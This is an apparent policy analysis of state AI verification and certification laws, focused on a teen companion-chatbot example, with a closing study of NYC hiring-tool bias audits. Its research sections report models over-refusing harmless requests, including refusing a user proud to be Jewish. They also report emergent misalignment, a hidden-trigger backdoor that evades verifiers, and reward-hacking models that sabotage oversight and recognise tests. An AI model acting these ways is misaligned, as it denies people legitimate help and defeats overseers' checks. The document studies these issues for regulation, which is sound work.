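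After these objections, the bill's author agreed to replace the defense with a presumption that the developer had taken due care. A plaintiff could overcome it with any admissible evidence the court found contrary, a far lower bar than Ohio's. The amended bill stalled in the Senate Appropriations Committee in May 2025, and the law enacted in 2026 has no presumption.

The Consumer Attorneys of California told the committee that courts can already consider whether a company followed good safety standards, so a sound certificate would help an honest company without any special rule. This seems right, but without one, companies have less reason to join a voluntary scheme. The committee suggested that the trust of customers and government buyers might be enough incentive, though Ohio's sponsors evidently think companies need more.

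### An injury with two causes

Suppose a 16-year-old talks to a companion chatbot every night. For a month it encourages her to eat very little, and she becomes weak and depressed. When she then tells it she is thinking of hurting herself, it encourages her, and she injures herself that night. A verifier had certified the chatbot against encouraging self-harm but had never examined its dieting advice. Her family sues for $1 million.

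Ohio's presumption applies if the injury "arose from a risk" that the verifier checked. If the verified risk only has to be one of the causes, the presumption protects the company for the whole injury, including any harm from dieting advice that nobody tested. If it has to be the only cause, the presumption no longer applies once the family's lawyer finds a second cause, which will rarely be hard in a case about months of conversation.

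A court could instead treat the two claims separately. The family would have to overcome the presumption for the self-harm reply, but would only have to prove ordinary negligence for the dieting advice. This approach best fits the bill's purpose of linking protection to named risks, although the bill refers to the plaintiff's injury, not to separate claims.

The court would still have to decide how much the family gets. If the jury attributed 70% of the injury to the dieting advice, the family might recover $700,000. But when negligence helps cause an injury that nobody can divide, the defendant is often liable for all of it, so the family might recover the full $1 million.

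The family could also leave the self-harm reply out of its complaint and sue only over the dieting advice. To claim the presumption, the company would then have to argue that its chatbot encouraged self-harm, which its certificate was supposed to make unlikely. If the company knew that the dieting advice was making vulnerable teenagers worse and hid this from the verifier, the family might be able to rebut the presumption for the entire injury.

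In Connecticut, the jury could consider the certificate when it discussed the self-harm reply but not when it discussed the dieting advice. Jurors may find it difficult to set the certificate aside once they know a state-approved verifier examined the chatbot. The judge could have them decide the dieting claim before they hear about the certificate, but this would make the trial longer.

| Law or bill | Claim about the self-harm reply | Claim about the dieting advice |
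|---|---|---|
| Ohio HB 628, as introduced | Presumption against liability | Probably no presumption, but the text is unclear |
| Connecticut HB 5222, as enacted | Jury may consider the verification | Jury may not consider it |
| California SB 813, as enacted | Jury may consider an audit | Jury may consider an audit unless the judge excludes it |
| California SB 813, March 2025 | Complete defense unless the misconduct was intentional | Complete defense unless the misconduct was intentional |

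If Ohio had licensed the verifier to check for "personal injury from using a chatbot", the presumption would cover both causes, even if the verifier had spread its tests over many harms and run only 20 on dieting advice. A broader certificate can therefore give a company more protection in court based on weaker evidence about each harm. This is a strong reason for Ohio's attorney general to reject broadly worded risks.

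### Changes to the product and its users

The example plan's evaluation boundary limits its findings to one version of the chatbot, but companies update chatbots often. Ohio's bill does not list changes that end a verification. Applicants must propose rules for reporting material changes in risk, and if a company conceals such a change, an injured user can use the concealment to rebut the presumption. But the certificate stays in force until somebody discovers the change.

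Connecticut's rule on reassessing a model after a material change also covers changes to its training data, and verifiers must have procedures for suspending the verification. The 2025 version of California's bill would have required each plan to set technical thresholds for when an update needs renewed certification. Such thresholds would help a company tell, before it releases an update, whether it has to contact the verifier.

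For a narrow certificate, the verifier has to ask only whether a change could affect how often the named harm occurs, but a broad certificate requires asking whether the change could affect any harm, and nearly every change could.

| Change to a companion chatbot | Certificate against encouraging self-harm | Certificate of overall safety |
|---|---|---|
| New underlying model | Repeat all the tests | Repeat all the tests |
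| Memory of earlier conversations | Repeat the self-harm tests with a history of past conversations | The same, plus tests for privacy leaks and emotional dependence |
| Voice calls | New tests, if the certificate covers only text | New tests for every harm that speech could cause |
| A tool for buying gifts | A quick check | Tests for fraud, overspending and security |
| Admission of users aged 13 to 15 | New scenarios and a full repeat | New scenarios for every harm to minors |
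| An advertising campaign that attracts many depressed users | Check that the scenarios still match the users | The same check for every harm |

In the last row, the software does not change. If twice as many users disclose self-harm and the chatbot's failure rate per disclosure stays the same, the number of harmful replies will double. A verifier that watches only for software updates would miss this increase.

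A certificate of a company's processes needs different triggers. For example, dismissing the team that reads complaints should prompt another audit.

Narrow triggers depend on somebody correctly predicting which changes are irrelevant. Even a new shopping tool can affect self-harm risk, because a suicidal teenager might ask the chatbot to buy something dangerous. The verifier could therefore run a small, fixed set of self-harm tests after every update. By the zero-failure formula, 299 conversations would give it a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure if the rate of harmful conversations had risen to 1%, but only a 26% chance if the rate had risen to 0.1%. A quick check can therefore catch a serious deterioration but can't replace the full test.

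The July text of the FRONTIER Act in the U.S. House of Representatives defines a "substantial modification" as a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, such as releasing its weights or adding a feature, that makes a new assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. This definition is nearly circular, since a developer would use it to find out whether a new assessment is necessary. The Under Secretary of Commerce would have 180 days after enactment to write more exact criteria.

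The same text also covers findings that become wrong even though the model stays the same, as could happen if someone published a new way around the model's safeguards. If new information convinces a verifier that its earlier finding of acceptable risk no longer holds, the verifier must report this to the government and the developer within seven days. The developer then has another seven days to tell the verifier how it will respond.

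### Changing the plan by notice

Verifiers also need to update their own methods. Under Ohio's bill, a verifier could change its requirements, benchmarks or audit methods at any time. For a material change, it would send the attorney general a written notice explaining why the new approach was better, and could adopt the change as soon as it delivered the notice. The attorney general would have six months to reject the change. If the attorney general did so, the verifier would have 30 days to revise its plan and decide whether it needed to reassess any systems.

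The version of Virginia's bill that the General Assembly received on January 14, 2026 gave verifiers even more freedom, letting them change their plans without telling anyone. The committee draft from two weeks later required verifiers to notify the state of any material change, including a change to the acceptable level of risk, and gave the state 180 days to disapprove it. The draft also covered what happens after a disapproval better than Ohio's bill does. The verifier would have to stop using the disapproved part, consult the state about reassessing systems it had already verified, and revoke or restrict those systems' verification where appropriate.

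Neither procedure is law. The Virginia General Assembly eventually passed *Chapter 426*, which only directs a state commission to study whether to create a framework for verifiers.

Changing plans by notice is fast. If teenagers start using a new slang term for self-harm, a verifier could add it to its tests the same week. But a verifier could also use the procedure to become more lenient. Suppose a chatbot has 50,000 conversations a month in which a minor discloses self-harm (an invented figure), and its verifier raises the limit from 1 harmful reply per 1,000 to 2. If the attorney general took the full six months to object and the verifier took another 30 days to comply, the new limit would have permitted about 350 extra harmful replies.

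Ohio's bill allows changes only for purposes such as using better technology, fixing known problems and making verification more effective, so loosening a limit should not qualify. But the verifier first judges whether a change qualifies, and it has clients who would like an easier test. The state could let stricter requirements take effect on notice and require approval for looser ones. Some changes, such as replacing one AI judge with another, would be hard to classify, and it would be safer to require approval for those too.

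### When an injury costs the verifier its license

Ohio's attorney general would have to revoke a verifier's license if a system it had verified caused "a material harm of the type" the verifier was supposed to prevent. The January draft in the Virginia General Assembly has nearly the same rule. Both proposals would let the state give the verifier a chance to fix the problem first, if the public interest requires it.

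This rule conflicts with the idea of an acceptable level of risk above zero. Suppose the chatbot with 50,000 disclosures a month exactly meets its limit of 1 harmful reply per 1,000. It gives 50 harmful replies a month, or 600 a year. If each harmful reply has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to an injury (also an invented figure), the expected number of injuries is 0.6 a year. The chance of at least one is

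1 − 0.999<sup>600</sup> ≈ 45%.

The chance rises to about 83% over three years. A verifier with ten clients of this size would almost certainly see an injury in its first year, even if every client met the target the state had approved.

To reduce the chance of an injury to 5% a year for a single such chatbot, the limit would have to be about 1 harmful reply per 11,700 disclosures. The verifier would need about 35,000 test conversations without a harmful reply, instead of 3,000. This stricter limit may be better for public safety, but Ohio's bill does not require applicants to calculate it. Any limit above zero would still leave some chance of an injury.

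The chance to fix the problem does not resolve the conflict, because the verifier may have nothing to fix if the plan worked as intended. The attorney general could still offer this chance as a formality, or interpret "material harm" or causation narrowly enough to avoid revoking the license, but verifiers would then depend on the attorney general's goodwill.

Revocation would also affect companies that had done nothing wrong. Ohio's presumption requires a licensed verifier, so if a verifier with 40 clients lost its license over one client's chatbot, the other 39 clients would apparently lose their protection in court until they found a replacement. An attorney general might therefore hesitate to revoke a license even when the verifier deserved to lose it.

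Strict revocation is useful because a verifier that loses nothing when people are hurt may get careless. But a verifier can also protect its license by avoiding popular chatbots and vulnerable users, where injuries are most likely, or by choosing to certify for harms that are hard to trace to a particular product. It would also have a reason to help its clients deny that their chatbots caused an injury.

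Mandatory revocation discourages verifiers from seeking very broad licenses in Ohio. If a license covered all personal injury from chatbots, almost any serious injury would be of the type named in the license and could trigger revocation. Companies would want a broad certificate because of the presumption, but issuing one would be dangerous for the verifier.

In Connecticut, the commissioner may revoke a verifier's approval after an injury of the named type if the injury "reflects a material deficiency" in the verifier's methods, standards or processes. The commissioner may also revoke it for other reasons, such as an ineffective verification process or the public interest. This approach is much more consistent with permitting some risk, but a verifier could dismiss each injury as part of the risk the state had accepted.

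Counting injuries would help the commissioner answer that argument. If 0.6 injuries are expected in a year, one injury would not be surprising, but the chance of three or more is only about 2%. If three occurred, either the chatbot was giving more harmful replies than the limit allowed or each reply was more dangerous than the plan's estimate. If the estimated risk of a catastrophe in a plan is one in a million, a single catastrophe would be strong evidence that the plan was wrong.

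Under the FRONTIER Act's July text, revocation of a verifier's license depends on whether the models it verified met the acceptable level of risk, not on whether an injury occurred. A verifier could keep its license by showing that it had reported the deficiency and recommended adequate corrections that the developer failed to make. This divides responsibility sensibly and gives verifiers a reason to report problems. However, the text also makes licensed verifiers immune from lawsuits over catastrophic harm from models they assessed, unless their willful misconduct caused death or serious physical injury. This immunity would leave verifiers with fewer reasons to be careful, apart from keeping their licenses.

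Under California's law, the agency deciding whether to suspend or terminate a designation must consider matters such as misrepresentation, conflicts of interest, poor records and cybersecurity lapses. Harm is not a listed ground, but the agency must also consider conduct that calls the verifier's competence into question, which might cover a verifier whose certified products keep injuring people. The 2025 version would have let the attorney general revoke a designation after any "significant harm" from a certified system, whether or not the certifier had looked for that kind of harm.

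However the state treats the verifier, someone has to bear the remaining risk. Under Ohio's bill, that would often be a teenager injured by one of the 600 harmful replies a year that the plan allows. The company could cite its certificate, and the family would have to overcome the presumption even though such an injury was fairly likely according to the plan's own figures.

### How people read the label

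Juries and parents may not notice how narrow a certificate is, as some research on food labels suggests. In *The "Organic" Path to Obesity?* (2010), Jonathon Schuldt and Norbert Schwarz found that people tended to judge organic cookies to be lower in calories than conventional ones, although "organic" describes how farmers grew the ingredients. Parents might similarly conclude that a chatbot certified against encouraging self-harm also gives sensible dieting advice. They may read a chatbot's certificate more carefully than a cookie's label because the decision is more serious, but they also have less experience with AI certificates than with food labels.

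Supporters of verification sometimes encourage the public to treat a certificate for one harm as grounds for much broader trust than it can justify. *ISE Magazine*'s "California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework" quotes Freedman, Hadfield's coauthor, as saying that SB 813 "gives the public a way to trust AI".

California's disclaimer of any state endorsement appears on the Government Operations Agency's website, but it may do little to correct this impression because a parent who sees "verified by a California-designated organization" in an app store is unlikely to visit that site. Connecticut requires companies to take part in its pilot "in a manner that is transparent to the public", and its consumer protection department could interpret this as requiring certificates to name the harms they cover.

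A better label would put the limits next to the claim: "Tested for encouraging self-harm in text chats with users aged 13 to 17. Not tested for dieting advice or privacy." A state could test this wording cheaply before adopting it. It could show some parents this label and others only the word "verified", then ask both groups which harms the verifier had checked and whether they would let a 14-year-old use the app. If many parents still thought the longer label covered dieting advice, the state would need to change the wording or require a test for that harm too.

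## Effects on harms the certificate does not name

Even if every parent read the label correctly, certifying that a chatbot doesn't encourage self-harm could change how often it causes other harms. A company preparing for the self-harm test might move engineers away from making the chatbot's dieting advice safer. It might also improve the chatbot in a way that makes its responses about both self-harm and dieting safer.

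### Rewarding one task out of two

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom studied this kind of problem in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). In their model, an employee has several tasks and the employer can measure only some of them. If the employer pays for results on the measured tasks, the employee may neglect the rest. One of their examples is a teacher who is paid according to pupils' test scores and so spends less time teaching creative thinking.

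For a chatbot company, let *a* be the weeks its engineers spend on self-harm each quarter and *b* the weeks they spend on dieting advice. Each week on either task is worth *v* to the company, because it protects the company's reputation and prevents lawsuits. The certificate adds *r* to the value of each week spent on self-harm. The work costs

*a*<sup>2</sup>/2 + *b*<sup>2</sup>/2 + *kab*,

where *k* describes how the tasks affect each other. If the same few engineers do both, a week on one makes the other more expensive, and *k* is positive. If both tasks need the same tool, such as a better way to recognize vulnerable users, *k* is negative. The company keeps adding weeks to each task until another week would cost as much as it is worth:

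*a* + *kb* = *v* + *r* and *b* + *ka* = *v*.

Suppose the company spends four weeks on each task without a certificate, and the certificate then adds *r* = 3. (All these numbers are invented, and *v* differs between rows so that every company starts with four weeks on each.)

| How the tasks relate | *k* | *v* | Weeks on self-harm | Weeks on dieting advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They compete | 0.5 | 6 | 8 | 2 |
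| They don't affect each other | 0 | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| They help each other | −0.5 | 2 | 8 | 6 |

When the tasks compete, the company increases its total safety work from eight weeks to ten but halves its work on dieting advice. If a week on dieting advice prevents three injuries and a week on self-harm prevents one, the company prevents 14 injuries instead of 16. The certificate would be accurate and fewer teenagers would self-harm, but more would be injured in total. When the tasks help each other, the company prevents 26 injuries instead of 16.

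Holmström and Milgrom concluded that an employer who can't measure an important task may do better to weaken the reward for the measured one, or to give the two tasks to different people. By this reasoning, Ohio's strong presumption against liability would draw more effort away from unnamed harms than Connecticut's weaker rule on evidence. Companies in either state would still put some effort into unnamed harms, because families could sue over harms such as those from dieting advice. A company could also assign separate staff to unnamed harms, though a verifier would have trouble checking that those people weren't helping with the certificate.

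In a small company, the two tasks probably compete for engineers' time. But *k* also depends on how the model responds to training, and the evidence on that is mixed.

### How training on one behavior changes others

All of a language model's behaviors depend on the same set of numbers, called weights. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, looked for the weights that three open models use to produce harmful answers. They set between 0.0005% and 0.001% of each model's weights to zero. When they chose the weights using only requests for malware, the models also produced much less hate speech and fewer instructions for physical harm. So some safety work probably helps with several harms at once. However, the altered models also refused more harmless questions about money. *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM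 Safety* (2026) reports that a model's general signal for "harm" does not fully explain its safety behavior, because signals specific to one category of harm also affect what it refuses.

*Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes the best-known example of a link between behaviors, a harmful one. Jan Betley and colleagues gave GPT-4o further training (fine-tuning) on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with an answer containing a security flaw it didn't mention. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, including some in favor of AI ruling over people. Copies trained on secure code, or on flawed code that users had requested for a security class, did not do this. *Nature* published a later version in January 2026.

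The size of the effect depends on which questions the model is asked. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers about 20% of the time on eight questions they had picked for interesting behavior, but 6% of the time on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. Betley and colleagues also trained a model to write flawed code only when a request contained a certain trigger. The model was broadly misaligned only when the trigger was present, so a verifier who didn't know the trigger would have seen a well-behaved model.

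Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, extended the work at OpenAI by training GPT-4o on wrong advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. Every subject produced broad misalignment. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice suggested bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme. They traced much of the effect to a pattern of activity inside the model that they called a "toxic persona". Training on about 200 harmless examples was enough to suppress the misalignment caused by insecure code. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar patterns in four open models and linked them to web pages about villains. Strengthening a single pattern could make aligned models misbehave up to 62% of the time.

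Later work suggests the effect is real but less general than it first appeared. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only two of 12 open models, both with over 200 billion weights. In five of seven cases, stopping the training early avoided the effect and kept at least 90% of the skill the model was supposed to learn. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), where half of the training data was ordinary conversation, only one of six models became significantly misaligned. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), Rao, Gong and colleagues reproduced the misalignment in one model, but the quick recovery others had reported largely disappeared once they made the good and bad answers equally long. Because the problem mostly appears in answers to harmless questions, they saw no strong sign of it on StrongREJECT, a standard set of harmful requests, and a verifier who sends only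 harmful requests could also miss it.

These experiments suggest that neglecting a harm the certificate doesn't name can worsen the harm it does name. If a company trains its chatbot on bad dieting advice, for example, the chatbot may start giving worse replies about self-harm too. The experiments don't show that certification makes chatbots worse, because a company preparing for a certificate would be training its chatbot to behave well. Training a chatbot to pass the verifier's tests is another risk. When OpenAI's researchers studied models that had learned to cheat on real coding tasks, they found more deception and more sabotage of oversight, but no broad misalignment.

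Training a model to avoid one harm can also make it safer in general. Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, started with a small model that gave unsafe answers to more than 90% of harmful requests. They trained each copy on 500 safe responses about either harassment or illegal acts and 500 ordinary helpful responses. On a broad test, even the copy that improved least gave harmful answers about 56 percentage points less often. About a third of its answers were still harmful, and models trained on many categories of harm did better. The starting model had no safety training, so a commercial chatbot would have much less room to improve this way.

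It is difficult to predict which other behaviors will change when a company retrains a model to reduce one harm. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) pushed three models toward each of 24 traits and measured the other 23. On average, the other traits moved about a quarter as far as the intended one. Training for cooperativeness made all three models more willing to help with harmful requests, which would be hard to guess from human psychology. Claude Opus 5.5 predicted the direction of these side effects correctly 64% of the time. The researchers recommend repeating safety evaluations after any fine-tuning, so a verifier who requires a company to retrain its chatbot on self-harm should also check the chatbot's other behavior afterwards.

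### Refusing harmless requests

A company can also pass a self-harm test by making its chatbot refuse more. In *OPIUM* (2026), researchers pushed a small Qwen model toward refusal by adjusting its internal activity. The model's compliance with harmful requests fell from 32.5% to 14.1%, but the share of harmless, risky-looking requests it fully answered also fell, from 56.3% to 38.4%. A more careful adjustment raised full answers to 61.3% and cut harmful compliance to 27.5%. The trade-off therefore depends partly on the method, although the more careful adjustment lost most of the reduction in harmful compliance.

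Comparisons between models give conflicting results. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 open models and found almost no correlation (−0.03) between refusing harmless requests and complying with harmful ones. Some models did well on both measures, and others did badly on both:

| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests answered unsafely |
|---|---|---|
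| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |

But in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) compared 134 models and found a strong trade-off between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77. Their harmless requests came from OR-Bench-Hard, a set chosen to be unusually easy to mistake for harmful ones, which may explain much of the difference. A competent model can easily tell a recipe from a bomb plan, but when a request is hard to classify, it may have to risk either refusing a harmless request or answering a harmful one.

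Recent frontier models show the same pattern. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that they refuse 0.4% to 2.8% of the harmless requests in XSTest, an older test, but 15% to 45% of those in the newer and harder FalseReject. Beam refused only 2.3% of 100,000 prompts from real users, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, but it answers fewer harmless requests that are close to harmful subjects. A verifier who checks for excessive refusals with everyday questions about homework and recipes would therefore find almost none. The test should use harmless requests near the named harm, such as a student's essay on self-harm or a question from someone worried about a friend.

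*RefusalBench* (2026) shows how a test for one named risk can check whether models refuse too much as well as too little. It gives 19 models 141 biology research prompts and 15 prompts that a model should refuse. A model that refuses everything would do well on the 15 and badly on the 141.

The verifier also has to test the finished product, because a separate filter may cause some of the refusals. On OR-Bench-Hard, a filter blocked 17.4% of the harmless prompts sent to Claude Opus 5 before the model could finish answering, and the model itself refused another 6.2%. Retraining the model would leave most of the combined refusals in place.

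Excessive refusal can hurt the people a certificate is supposed to protect. Al Hasan and Biswas found that Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.3% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people, and an earlier Llama model refused to respond to a user who said they were proud to be Jewish. If a certificate against hate speech measured only hateful replies, these refusals would count as successes.

### Whether safety tests measure different things

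If all safety tests measured one underlying quality, a verifier could test one harm and infer the rest. Richard Ren and colleagues raised a related concern in *Safetywashing* (2024). They found that models' rankings on many safety benchmarks closely followed their general ability, so a developer could present progress in ability as progress in safety.

In a more recent study, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues analyzed eight safety benchmarks and found that a single factor explained 47% of the variation between models, while three explained 77%. The three were strictness in refusing, truthfulness, and a factor for harm that depends on context. Strictness and truthfulness were almost uncorrelated (0.01). Bad dieting advice is often false, so we can infer little about a chatbot's dieting advice from how well it refuses dangerous requests.

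*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong et al., 2026) compares 53 models on 56 benchmarks and finds that safety benchmarks for the same concept often correlate only weakly. Accuracy on BBQ, a test of bias, correlated more closely with models' reasoning ability than with other bias tests. BBQ is often the only bias benchmark developers report when they release a commercial model. A verification plan that names "bias" as its harm and measures it with BBQ could therefore certify a model for its reasoning ability rather than for low bias.

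*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that three safety benchmarks for AI agents ranked the same 18 models very differently. Llama-3.1-8B was the safest model on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, but one of the worst at resisting instructions hidden in its inputs. An agent's AgentHarm score improves with every step it fails to complete, so a weak model may look safe because it is incompetent. How closely safety scores tracked ability also depended on the scoring rule. On R-Judge, which tests whether models can spot unsafe behavior in records, one measure of accuracy correlated with general knowledge at 0.71, while the share of safe records that models correctly recognized correlated at only 0.16.

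The same study shows that small samples can mislead. Across seven models, there appeared to be a trade-off between two kinds of safety (a correlation of −0.64), but it vanished when the researchers tested 18. All these correlations compare different models at one time, so they can't show how improving a chatbot's replies about self-harm would affect its dieting advice. To learn that, a verifier has to test the same chatbot before and after the change.

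### Reporting harms outside the license

The Ohio General Assembly's bill and the January draft in the Virginia General Assembly both require verifiers to report risks they aren't licensed to check. Virginia's draft covers any "additional, significant risk" that a verifier observes during its assessments, so a verifier could leave out a risk by deciding that it wasn't significant. Ohio's bill has no test of significance, so it would produce longer reports, possibly with many trivial entries.

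Reporting takes little effort, since the verifier only writes down what it has already noticed. But a verifier that tests only for self-harm will notice little else, and neither text requires it to look. It also has a reason not to look, since clients may dislike a verifier that reports their other problems. The reports are annual and anonymized, so if a verifier found in February that a chatbot was giving dangerous dieting advice, the state might not hear about it until the following winter, and parents would not learn which chatbot it was. Requiring verifiers to tell the company and the regulator about serious risks immediately would fix the delay with little extra work.

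Reporting a risk doesn't require anyone to reduce it, but Ohio's bill requires a verifier to revoke its verification if a company fails to follow its own AI governance policies. If those policies include a promise to correct serious risks from any source, the verifier could act on dieting advice even if it isn't licensed to verify that risk. A verifier could ask for such a promise before accepting a client, though companies might respond by writing vaguer policies.

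### A light screen

A verifier could also run a few tests for each harm it doesn't certify, perhaps as part of the core of a modular plan. If it held 50 conversations on each of 11 unnamed harms, plus 50 harmless conversations close to each, the 1,100 conversations would cost about $2,000 at the $1.84 per test used earlier. If the chatbot gave dangerous dieting advice in 10% of conversations on that harm, the tests would almost certainly catch it. If it did so in 1% of them, the chance of catching it would be 39%, and at 0.1% the chance would be 5%.

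Choosing questions carefully can make a screen cheaper. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated a model's full score on several benchmarks from about ten questions, choosing each one based on the model's earlier answers. This cut the cost by 97% to 99%. But even an accurate estimate of a benchmark score doesn't cover what the benchmark omits, including harms that develop over a long conversation.

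The verifier should run the screen before and after the company prepares for the certificate. If dieting advice is much worse in the second screen, the preparation may have caused it. The certificate should list these harms as "screened", with the number of tests, because a company would otherwise advertise 50 clean conversations as if they were as strong evidence as 3,000.

### Surprise tests

Companies may still prepare for a screen they know about, as some carmakers did when a crash test struck only the driver's side. To prevent this, a verifier could choose two of the 11 unnamed harms at random each quarter and test them without notice. Each harm would then have a 55% chance of being tested within a year. Detecting a failure rate of 1% with 95% confidence takes 299 conversations per harm. At that sample size, the random tests would cost about $4,400 a year, compared with $24,000 for testing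 all 11 harms every quarter.

In the numerical example where the tasks compete, suppose surprise tests make each week on dieting advice worth an extra 1.5 to the company, half of what the certificate adds for self-harm. The company would return to four weeks on dieting advice and still spend seven weeks on self-harm. A 50% chance of a surprise test would have roughly this effect if failing that test harmed the company as much as failing the self-harm test.

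That condition may be hard to meet. It is unclear whether an Ohio verifier could revoke a self-harm certificate because of a failed test on dieting, so the verifier might need the company to agree to this in a contract. Random selection would also seem unfair to a company that drew its weakest subject while a competitor drew an easy one. And outsiders can't check a secret test, although the verifier could publish the questions after it had finished using them.

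Secrecy also fails if the chatbot recognizes the test. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tried to detect this from odd patterns of answers, such as passing hard questions and failing easy ones. Their method caught at least 80% of models they had instructed to be extra cautious on only some questions, and wrongly flagged 10% of ordinary models. A company that had honestly improved only its self-harm replies might produce a similar pattern, so a flag should lead to more tests rather than a penalty.

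### Adding harms after incidents

Screens and surprise tests cover only harms that somebody has thought of, but incident reports can reveal others. A regulator could collect the reports that companies send their verifiers and require a test for a harm after, say, three confirmed injuries of the same kind. It would have to combine reports from all verifiers, because if four verifiers had two cases each, none would reach the threshold alone.

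This approach requires staff who can investigate reports and rules that protect injured users' privacy, but its greatest drawback is that people are hurt before the regulator acts. If one injury in 20 leads to a confirmed report (an invented figure), about 60 people will have been injured by the time the regulator has three reports. Writing and licensing a plan for the new harm would add further delay. Counting near misses, such as a dangerous reply that a parent noticed in time, would help the regulator act sooner.

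Incident reports would still miss harms that nobody connects to a chatbot, such as a friendship that slowly ends. They would also miss harm that moves to another product. If a certified chatbot refuses to talk to a teenager, the teenager may open an uncertified one, and neither company would record an incident. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that reducing hazards one component at a time may not reduce harm overall, because harm often comes from how components interact. Its example is New Orleans, where $14.5 billion of new flood defenses after Hurricane Katrina addressed the broken levees but not the weakened public services that had also contributed to the deaths. To find out whether teenagers are safer, a regulator would need data such as their emergency visits for self-harm and eating disorders, whichever chatbot they used.

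## Evidence from AI audits, safeguards and driverless cars

No IVO program has produced outcome data of that kind yet. The available evidence on checks of AI comes from a New York law on biased hiring tools, developers' defenses against misuse, European audits of large online platforms, and the crash record of Waymo's driverless taxis. These cases differ in much more than scope, so they allow only a rough comparison between narrow and broad checks.

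### New York's audits of hiring tools

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) forbids employers to screen candidates with an automated tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. Employers must post a summary of the results on their websites and notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. Enforcement began in July 2023.

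The audit covers only one harm, which is unequal results by sex, race or ethnicity. The city's rules prescribe the calculation. For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor divides the number selected from each group by the number who applied to get a *selection rate*, then divides that by the highest rate of any group to get an *impact ratio*. In the city's worked example, a tool selects 412 of 797 white applicants (52%) and 170 of 390 Black applicants (44%), so the impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.84. The auditor makes the same calculation for men and women, and for combinations such as Asian women.

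American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.5 can comply by publishing that figure, although the employer may still be breaking other laws against discrimination.

Some tools score applicants instead of selecting them. For these, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median. This can hide a large disparity if the employer interviews only the top 5% of applicants. Men and women could be equally likely to score above the median, giving a perfect ratio of 1, even if men got nearly all the interviews.

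Ratios are also unstable for small groups. In the city's example, the tool selects seven of 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.79. Selecting one more would have raised the ratio to 0.90. The rules therefore let auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This is statistically reasonable, but it means that audits often include no results for the smallest groups.

### What employers published

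*Null Compliance* (2024) describes an early attempt to find out whether employers were obeying the law. In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched for the audits and notices of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. After checking the results and contacting employers, the researchers had found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13; 11 employers had published both.

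These numbers don't show that the other employers broke the law. Some may not have used automated tools, and others may have sent notices directly to applicants. An employer can also decide that its tool isn't covered, because the city's rules apply only if the employer relies solely on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. For example, a company that gives a tool's score 40% of the weight and an interview 30% needs an audit, but a company that gives each 40% doesn't, even if both use identical software.

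The researchers call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can count the employers that publish audits but not the ones that should have. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. The sample also came mostly from companies that hire Cornell students, so it may not represent shops or warehouses.

Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, the four-fifths threshold. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market violate the four-fifths rule, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Publishing a bad ratio could help a rejected applicant sue. An Ohio certificate would instead protect the company in court, so Ohio's companies would have more reason to show their certificates.

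A later, larger study, *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), collected 116 audits that employers, vendors and auditors had published by early November 2024. In 53% of them, at least one ratio was below 0.8. This result conflicts less with the earlier study than it seems to, because the earlier study counted ratios and this one counted audits. A full audit can include 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race and ethnicity, and 14 for combinations. If each ratio had an independent 2.3% chance of being below 0.8, as in the earlier study, about 42% of full audits would contain at least one.

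Many of the audits were also poor evidence. Sixteen percent of the reports used "test data" instead of records from real hiring, and some of this data had little to do with how the tool worked. One auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function. Employers could also pool data with other users of the same tool, so readers often couldn't tell how much of an audit's data came from the company that posted it.

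Missing information was more common. In 83% of the audits, the auditor didn't know the race or sex of some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter by assuming that all the unknown applicants belonged to one group. If *s* people from a group were selected out of *n* who applied, and *x* applicants are unknown, the group's true selection rate is between

*s*/(*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*)/(*n* + *x*).

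The city's example has 250 applicants of unknown sex or race. Applying the formula to it, with white applicants' selection rate held at 52%, gives these ranges:

| Group | Selected / applied | Reported impact ratio | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hispanic or Latino | 204 / 408 | 0.97 | 0.60 to 1.33 |
| Asian | 302 / 616 | 0.95 | 0.67 to 1.23 |
| Black or African American | 170 / 390 | 0.84 | 0.51 to 1.27 |
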